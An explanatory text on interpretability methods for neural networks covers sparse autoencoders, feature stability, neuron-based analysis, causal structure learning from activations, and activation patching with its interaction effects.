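An ordinary SAE has no pairs to learn from. It relies on the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one activation vector h. Its encoder computes a longer vector z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild h:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function σ makes every entry of z zero or positive. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction in h. Researchers call the two together a feature. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ to minimise

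‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance. The directions are kept at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making them longer. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries.

The penalty can determine the choice of features when independence does not. Suppose a request produces caution of strength 3 and no formality, so that a₁ and a₂ are both 2.12. The penalty is 3λ with a caution feature and 4.24λ with features for a₁ and a₂. If caution and formality both have strength 3, then a₁ is 4.24 and a₂ is 0, so the penalty is 6λ with separate features for caution and formality but only 4.24λ with features for a₁ and a₂. The penalty therefore favors separating two concepts in an SAE only if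 they often occur apart.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that sparsity can determine the directions uniquely. They assume that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most K out of M directions, that one can recover the directions' strengths from the vector, and that the inputs cover every set of K directions thoroughly. Any other set of directions that also describes every vector exactly must then allow at least K directions per vector, and at least 2K if it contains fewer than M in total. The theorem does not show that language models have such directions. The researchers acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption.

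Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason to doubt that directions make good nodes. He trained a single steering vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two vectors that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so they may be unusual. They still show that a direction can have different effects at different strengths, which would make it a poor node.

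### Do the same features come back?

If SAEs found the variables that a network uses, training a second SAE on the same activations should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction, and the two decoder vectors did too. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them, and SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations,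 so a clear interpretation does not show that a feature will recur.

Smaller SAEs are more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with just 15 features to sort the steps in a model's reasoning, and found that 93.3 percent of features matched across five training runs. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 percent of the features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's if almost every SAE learns a core of common features, and larger SAEs add many others that depend on the starting weights.

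In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none; the average reappearance rate was about 75 percent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

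Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. This is the same ambiguity as with a₁ and a₂, where the data determine the plane but not the axes. An investigator could treat such a region as one node with several dimensions, or use only the stable features and accept an incomplete graph.

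### Does a readable feature reflect something the network learned?

A stable method can still make the same mistake every time, so researchers usually also check whether the features make sense. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature based on examples of text that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations, and applied this test. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

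A likely explanation is that text has a sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of that structure. The features would then be real and readable, but they would describe the input. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

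*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists several kinds of method besides SAEs that produce plausible explanations of random networks, including some causal analyses. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard statistical analysis of brain scans showed signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against explicit alternatives.

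With artificial data, one can compare an SAE's features with the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, so a rare but dangerous behaviour could easily have no node.

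Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, the directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That version could therefore learn a lot, so its scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. Even so, the scores cannot show that an SAE has found the network's own variables.

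### The return to neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs because neurons seemed unsuitable. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, and cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents them as overlapping directions.

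One advantage of neurons over directions in the residual stream is that the network itself determines them, so an investigator does not have to train a second network to find them. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would generally change the result. In many models, however, one could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and the outputs would be exactly the same, so nothing in the computation favours one set of axes for the stream.

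In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the early evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7 percent have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. For example, his Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

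The choice of nodes also depends on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

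A readable graph needs few nodes as well as clear ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. The paper also found that most neurons have one dominant role but some are polysemantic.

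The remaining few percent can still be a very large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read a graph of that size, so an investigator would have to group the neurons, which can create or hide dependences in the ways described above.

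The best nodes may differ between parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She does not expect them among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, a graph could use neurons as nodes for the MLPs but would still need learned directions for the residual stream.

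### Inferring the variables and their order together

Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) treats the choice of variables as part of the inference. A finite factored set describes every outcome as a combination of factor values, with exactly one outcome for each combination. Any way of sorting the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one more factor. Garrabrant proves that two variables' histories share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This result is the theory's counterpart of d-separation.

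Suppose a log records whether each prompt is in English or French and whether the reply is in English or French, but not which came first. A fifth of prompts are in French, and the model switches language 10 percent of the time, whatever the language of the prompt. PC finds only that the two variables are dependent, so it cannot direct the link. Garrabrant's method also considers a third variable, "switch", which is whether the two languages differ. Switch is independent of the prompt's language but not of the reply's, since 31 percent of French replies involve a switch and only 3 percent of English ones do.

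If the independence is not a coincidence, the histories of the prompt and the switch share no factors. The reply and the switch together determine the prompt, so every factor in the prompt's history must be in the reply's history or the switch's. Since the prompt and the switch share no factors, all of the prompt's factors must be in the reply's history. By the same reasoning, the reply's history also contains every factor in the switch's. The reply therefore depends on everything the prompt depends on, plus the switch's factors, so the prompt came first. The switch has the same role as the noise in an additive noise model, but this argument doesn't require specifying an equation in advance.

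The inference depends on an exact pattern. If the model switched after 10 percent of English prompts and 15 percent of French ones, the switch would no longer be independent of the prompt, and the inference would fail. If exactly half of the prompts were in French, the switch would also be independent of the reply, and the same reasoning would also imply that the reply comes before the prompt. The method therefore needs an assumption much like faithfulness. The number of possible variables is also a problem. There are 15 ways to group the four outcomes of two yes-or-no variables, but more than 10 billion ways to group the sixteen outcomes of four such variables. With so many candidates and limited data, some will appear independent by chance.

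A more basic objection for neural networks concerns the meaning of "before". If Y is a function of X, every factor in Y's history is also in X's history. Each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's, so under this definition a later layer never comes after an earlier one, even though the network computes it afterwards.

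## What does structure learning find when it is run on a network's activations?

A neural network is in several ways an ideal subject for structure learning. Engineers know its wiring, and the order of the layers fixes the direction of every possible arrow. Investigators can record every value on as many prompts as their budget allows, so a confounder stays hidden only if the analysis leaves it out. But nobody knows which of the possible links matter for a given behaviour, and a transformer has many. All its components share the residual stream, so its wiring diagram contains nearly every arrow that the layer order allows.

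However, activations lack the noise that the theory relies on. They are deterministic functions of the input and vary only because prompts differ. Determinism can make PC delete true links, as it did with the risk score and the flag. Regression, a natural alternative, can recover every arrow of a linear model with independent noise once the order is known, but a network is not linear and its activations have no independent noise.

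### A test on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have a related problem, because they can record large amounts of activity but cannot check their conclusions against a known design. Jonas and Kording therefore tried the field's standard methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games.

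One of the methods was Granger causality, which tests whether a signal can be predicted better from its own past and another signal's past than from its own past alone. Jonas and Kording applied it to the average activity of five regions of the chip. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for another it found communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

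Other methods also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. They also disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on artificial systems of known design before trusting them on brains.

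### Regression with a known order

Researchers can now run that kind of test on methods for language models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduce CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits using recorded activations alone. For each component j, it predicts the activation xⱼ from the activations xᵢ of earlier components, choosing the weights Aᵢⱼ that minimise

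average of (xⱼ − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼxᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ |Aᵢⱼ|

The average is over prompts, and every nonzero weight becomes an arrow from i to j. The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. Suppose there is only one predictor, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its weight would be b without the penalty. If b is positive, the penalty shrinks the weight to b − λ/2, or to zero if b is less than λ/2.

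The weights form a matrix A, with the components listed in the order the network computes them. CircuitLasso fixes at zero every entry that would point backwards or join two components at the same location. This makes A block upper triangular and rules out cycles. NOTEARS needed a special condition to do that, but CircuitLasso only has to solve separate regressions, which standard software does quickly. Because the architecture determines the order, CircuitLasso also can't infer it from differences in variance, as NOTEARS did on simulated data.

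Yin and colleagues call the regression a surrogate for the network's nonlinear computation and aim to recover only a "dependency skeleton", meaning which components influence which others. They do not claim that the graph is identifiable, and they warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. The part of xⱼ that the regression does not predict is an error of linear approximation, not noise.

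They tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used its 16 main synthetic networks and one network for indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-IG, which use gradients to estimate how replacing activations would change the output. In the table, each missing or false link counts as one error. The figures for the 16 synthetic networks are averages of the published results for each network, and the last row is a graph with no links.

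| Method | Errors, all 17 networks | Errors, 16 synthetic networks | Share of true links found, synthetic | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 30% | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49% | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 40% | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | 2.06 | – | about 60 |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 0% | – |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast, because it runs each prompt through the network once and needs no gradients. This speed advantage is not guaranteed, since the computation the regressions need grows with the square of the number of locations in the network.

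The benchmark supports the claim that regression can match a good gradient-based method, but neither method reliably recovers the circuit. Nine of the synthetic networks have only two true links. EAP-IG found one of the two links in all nine networks, while CircuitLasso found one link in seven networks and none in the other two. On five of the 16 networks, CircuitLasso made at least as many errors as an empty graph would. In one of these, it missed all three true links and added two false ones. Judging from the averages, CircuitLasso and EAP-IG each made about 16 errors on the indirect-object network, and EAP made about 12.

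CircuitLasso also averages each activation over all the tokens in a prompt, so its graph cannot show attention heads moving information from one token to another.

### A false link with unlimited data

Regression can draw a false link even when the investigator has recorded every relevant variable. Suppose one layer has a feature a for how dangerous a request looks, with values 0, 1 and 2 in a third of prompts each. Another feature in the same layer, b, is 1 when a request sounds urgent and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for 90 percent of the most dangerous requests and 10 percent of the others. A feature y in the next layer depends only on danger:

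y = max(0, a − 1)

So y is 1 for the most dangerous requests and 0 for the rest. With unlimited data and a negligible penalty, the best linear prediction gives a weight of 0.36 to a and 0.35 to b. The regression therefore produces an arrow to y from each, although changing b would not change y. Urgency (b) improves the prediction because it partly makes up for the bend in the true equation, which a straight line in a cannot reproduce. A heavier penalty would remove the false link, but also true links of similar strength.

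A nonlinear regression would get this example right, because a fully predicts y. It would fail if the investigator's SAE had missed the danger feature. Urgency would then be the only candidate, and its weight would rise to 0.77. The regression would also fail if urgency accompanied all the most dangerous requests and no others, because b would then equal y in every prompt. An investigator who suspects such a coincidence can write calm but dangerous requests and urgent but harmless ones. This is easier than finding the equivalent patients for a medical study, but the investigator has to know which two features to separate.

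Pooling prompts creates a similar problem. Two features that are unrelated within each of two tasks will be correlated in the combined data if both are more active in one task than in the other. Pooling can also merge different mechanisms, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used gradient-based methods and activation patching to look for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for adding numbers and for recalling which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserved on its own, where 1 means all of it. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit learned from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes.

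An investigator could not tell from those last two scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms. Even within one task, changing the wording, complexity or subject of the prompts often changed the circuit. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of such variants, and each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in only 43 pairs. CircuitLasso likewise learns one graph from all its prompts, so its arrows may describe an average of several mechanisms.

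### From components to readable features

A method that needs little compute is attractive mainly because it can handle SAE features, which are far more numerous than attention heads and MLPs. Yin and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 features at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, which gives about 1.07 billion possible links between each pair of neighbouring layers. Their data were 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They ran a regression from each layer to the next, and a final one from the last layer's features to the linguists' labels.

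Many of the resulting paths look sensible. A feature for words ending in "-self" has a counterpart in each of the four layers before it, and the graph links them in a chain. To check the label of the last feature in the chain, the researchers replaced "himself" with "him" in the sentence "He said that himself was hungry", and the feature's activation fell from 1.35 to 0.

Other links are more doubtful. Yin and colleagues call an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature in the next layer spurious, and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. They also point to an arrow from a feature for eating food to a later one for hunger, which they say runs against the causal order, since people are hungry before they eat. That arrow need not be a mistake, because it concerns the order in which the network computes things, and a network can use a mention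 of food to infer that someone is hungry.

The final regression had fewer training sentences than features. Without a penalty on its weights, it classified 99.4 percent of the training sentences correctly but only 71.1 percent of new ones. The best penalty raised accuracy on new sentences to 72.8 percent, but a penalty heavy enough to shrink the weights almost to zero still gave 69.1 percent, so the features added less than four percentage points. Because this regression predicts the linguists' verdict, its links show what one can read from the last layer, not how GPT-2 uses that information.

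Yin and colleagues also checked their graph by switching off features inside GPT-2. By their measures, it performed about as well as the graph from SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They tested individual links only by deleting weights from the regression, which cannot show whether the network itself uses those links.

Such a method can be useful even if its graph is unreliable. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to infer people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were strongly correlated. They ranked the SAE features of one layer by their regression weights, identified the gender-related ones by hand, removed them and retrained the classifier. With Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy on biographies without the correlation rose from 70.8 to 96.9 percent. SHIFT reached 96.0 percent but took about eight times as long. This application needed only a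 list of predictive features from one layer, without any arrows between them.

### Other graphs from passive activations

Some researchers have tried to learn the arrows without using the layer order. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) took 64 SAE features from one layer of GPT-2 Medium and learned a graph over them with the same acyclicity condition as NOTEARS. Using 300 examples from each of three reasoning tests, they obtained graphs with 226 to 260 arrows.

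These arrows cannot be direct causes inside the network, because all the features in a layer are functions of the same activations and none is computed from another. The directions may only reflect which features vary more. Meherab and colleagues support the graphs with a score that compares the effect of removing well-connected features with that of removing random ones. Their graphs averaged 5.65, where 1 is chance. But they calculated the effects from the fitted equations and never changed an activation in GPT-2. A feature with no outgoing arrows has no effect in those equations by definition, so the score mostly measures the connectivity that was used to choose the features.

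Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used passive data to propose groups of features, then tested them by intervening on the network. They linked SAE features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations across the tokens of a prompt correlated above 0.9. After they discarded features that are active in many contexts, small connected groups remained, such as one for China and one for languages. When they switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's language with "English".

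Swaps of this kind succeeded 96 percent of the time for countries but only 48 percent of the time for verbs, where the tasks included giving a synonym or a past tense. The successes show that the groups affect the model's answers, but they do not test the links within a group. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a high correlation may only mean that the same information is still present in the next layer.

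Comparing a passive graph with an experimental one can also make them seem to agree more than they do. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model trained on data from individual cells. Of the features that changed when the researchers switched off earlier ones, 91 to 95 percent also appeared as targets in a graph based on which features were active together. The study treats this as validation, but the two graphs had no source features in common, so they could not share any links. The comparison shows that the graphs involve similar later features, but not whether the passive graph found the right causes.

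*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses passive data more cautiously. It sorts 258 features of a driving model into families by linking features that tend to be active in the same scenes. The links have no direction, and a correlation is enough to justify them.

### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Several of these results would be easier to judge beside the result of the same analysis on a network that cannot have learned the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The investigator first chooses a score for how well an explanation fits and calculates it for the trained network. The next step is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

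p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty random copies are enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. These probes were using information already present in the words, as the readable SAE features of random networks probably were too. A probe's success on the trained network is therefore no evidence that training put the information there.

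For circuits, the accuracy of CircuitLasso's predictions from one layer to the next is a poor score for this test. Later activations in a random network still depend on earlier ones, so CircuitLasso would find links there too, and some would be real parts of the computation. A better score is how well the circuit preserves the behaviour under study, which a random network does not have. Other controls are narrower. Randomising one block of layers tests whether training that block mattered, and shuffling the linguists' verdicts would test whether the final regression on GPT-2 had found more than chance patterns.

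More than one explanation can pass such a test. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output Y is 1 if either component is 1. In data collected without intervening on the network, A, B and Y are always equal. CircuitLasso could predict Y from A alone, from B alone, or from any mixture wA + (1 − w)B with w between 0 and 1. Every choice fits perfectly and has the same penalty, λ, so neither more data of this kind nor a preference for small weights can distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, unless an experiment can separate them. In this example an experiment can show that both links are real, because when X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 makes Y equal 1.

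## What do experiments inside the network add?

Experiments are informative because they can produce combinations of values that never occur on their own, such as A = 1 with B = 0 in the last example. In theory, a modest number of experiments identifies a whole causal graph. In a language model, however, changing one part often causes other parts to change in response, which can hide the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

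### How an experiment splits an equivalence class

The earlier table of remarks, caution and refusals fitted three graphs equally well. Suppose an investigator now switches the cautious state on or off at random in each conversation, which cuts every arrow into C. The three graphs predict different results:

| Graph | Remarks, caution on / off | Refusals, caution on / off |
|---|---|---|
| T → C → R | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
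| T ← C → R | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% |
| T ← C ← R | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% |

One experiment on the middle variable therefore separates all three (Eberhardt 2013, *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*). Randomising the remark would have separated only the chain from the other two.

*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) extends Verma and Pearl's test to experiments. Two graphs with the same adjacencies and v-structures remain indistinguishable if, for each experiment, deleting the arrows into the variables it sets leaves both graphs with the same adjacencies. This requires that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment, possibly a passive one. Under an equivalent rule in *Causal Structure Learning* (2022), which is easier to use, an experiment on a set of variables reveals the direction of every link between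 a variable in the set and one outside it.

### How many experiments identify a graph?

If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine any causal graph with N > 2 variables. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) prove this in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, assuming faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no cycles, enough data to get every independence right, and an investigator who can randomise any variable. When the investigator randomises X, they can still detect which of the other variables are adjacent to each other. If X and Z are adjacent, Z varies with X exactly when the arrow runs from X to Z. After N − 1 experiments, every pair includes at least one randomised variable. In the worst case, no strategy needs fewer experiments, even one that chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

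Randomising several variables at once, independently of one another, takes far fewer experiments than randomising them one at a time. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012, dating from 2005) shows that log₂N + 1 experiments are enough for N variables. Each pair of variables needs an experiment that randomises exactly one of the two. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so these three experiments cover every pair.

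But variable 111 is randomised in every experiment, which cuts the arrows into it, so an arrow into it looks the same as no link. A fourth, passive experiment resolves this. With seven variables, one can leave out 111, and three experiments are enough. In general, the extra experiment is necessary only when N is a power of 2.

For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, these results give 143 experiments if the researcher randomises one head at a time, and 8 if any number can be randomised at once. If the limit is eight heads at once, a further bound in the same paper gives 44. Each experiment is a design that needs many runs. The order of the layers already gives the direction of every arrow in a network, so randomising activations is useful there mainly because it supplies the independent variation that passively observed activations lack.

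Hidden common causes make the task much harder. Suppose the remark causes caution and caution causes refusal, while one unrecorded feature of the request affects both remark and refusal, and another affects both caution and refusal. To find out whether the remark also affects refusal directly, the investigator has to set both the remark and caution. Randomising the remark alone is not enough, because the remark also affects refusal through caution, and conditioning on caution creates an association between remark and refusal through the second hidden feature. Randomising caution alone leaves the first hidden feature linking remark and refusal.

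Eberhardt gives probabilities for two such models, one with the direct arrow and one without, that agree exactly on passive data and on every experiment that sets a single variable. For N recorded variables, some graphs can be told apart only by experiments that set all but one of them at once. Assumptions can replace some of these experiments. Suppose the effects are linear, and the remark raises caution by a and caution raises refusal by b. The total effect of the remark on refusal is then ab unless there is a direct arrow. Single-variable experiments can measure all three numbers and so test for the arrow. A graph of a network has hidden causes whenever it leaves components out, as a graph of attention heads leaves out the MLPs.

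An investigator can sometimes stop before identifying the graph. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes a method that starts with a list of candidate models, runs an intervention for which their predictions differ, and discards the models that predicted wrongly. It stops and issues a certificate when the remaining models make the same prediction for every intervention up to a chosen cost. The researchers tested it on image classifiers that read three coloured digits whose hue varied with their size. The classifiers made no errors on new images of this kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the answers did not match the digits' shapes 26 percent of the time. The method needed 13.6 edits per image on average. Its guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied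 on, twenty random checks refuted 69 percent of the certificates that covered interventions on that unit.

### Activation patching and two indirect effects

The usual experiment on a language model is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. The researcher can also put a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether the model no longer answers "Paris".

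These two directions measure different quantities. Let a be the prompt that produces the behaviour and a′ the other prompt. Write Y(a) for the output on a, measured as a number, and Y(a, M(a′)) for the output on a when component M takes the value it has on a′. The natural indirect effect is the loss from changing M alone, and the pure indirect effect is the gain from restoring M alone:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

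PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

(Pearl used the first name for the second quantity, but most work on transformers uses the names as here.) Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two differ by an interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE

INT measures how much the effect of M depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the example with A and B, both components copy X, and Y is 1 if either of them is 1. Let X be 1 on prompt a and 0 on a′. Setting A alone to 0 on prompt a has no effect on Y because B is still 1, so the NIE is 0. Setting A alone to 1 on a′ raises Y from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1 and INT is −1. A researcher who only switched off components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If Y were 1 only when both A and B were 1, the NIE would be 1, the PIE 0 and INT +1.

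Such interactions are possible for every component of a transformer, because the residual stream always carries other information around it. INT is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the NIE and PIE ranked attention heads almost identically on a grammar task where the prompts differed in one word (rank correlation 0.996). On indirect object identification, the task about Mary, John and the apple, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the second prompt used different names with none repeated.

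Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 transformers whose weights were compiled from small programs. Researchers use such networks to test circuit-finding methods. INT was zero everywhere in 99 of them, so a method that scores components one at a time may do well on these networks and still fail on a trained language model.

### What a probe, a patch and a counterfactual each support

Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal to show how much a researcher can conclude from each kind of evidence. The table also includes three common methods that they sort the same way.

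| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | One can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Patching the layer changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change works for this run | Whether it works for other prompts |
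| An SAE rebuilds the activations from a few features | The features are a sparse description of the activations | Whether they are the only such description |
| A written description predicts when a feature is active | The description separates active from inactive cases | Whether the feature has the causal role described |
| Removing a circuit changes the behaviour | The removal has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether the behaviour depends on this circuit alone |

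A researcher can check the counterfactual in the third row by rerunning the prompt with the activation edited. This tests the effect of changing that activation. It tests whether the model would have refused if it had been more cautious only if the edit changed caution and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues therefore regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

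### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The second row of the table also needs a caveat, because patching a component may change little even when the model normally relies on it. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) found the standard example when they mapped the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads, the name movers, write the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating these heads, or switching them off, lowers the margin between the correct and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The margin is measured in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. It falls so little because eight backup heads compensate, and their combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum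 of their separate effects.

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated a layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B, later layers partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair. Like the cancelling paths described earlier, self-repair can make a strong cause look weak.

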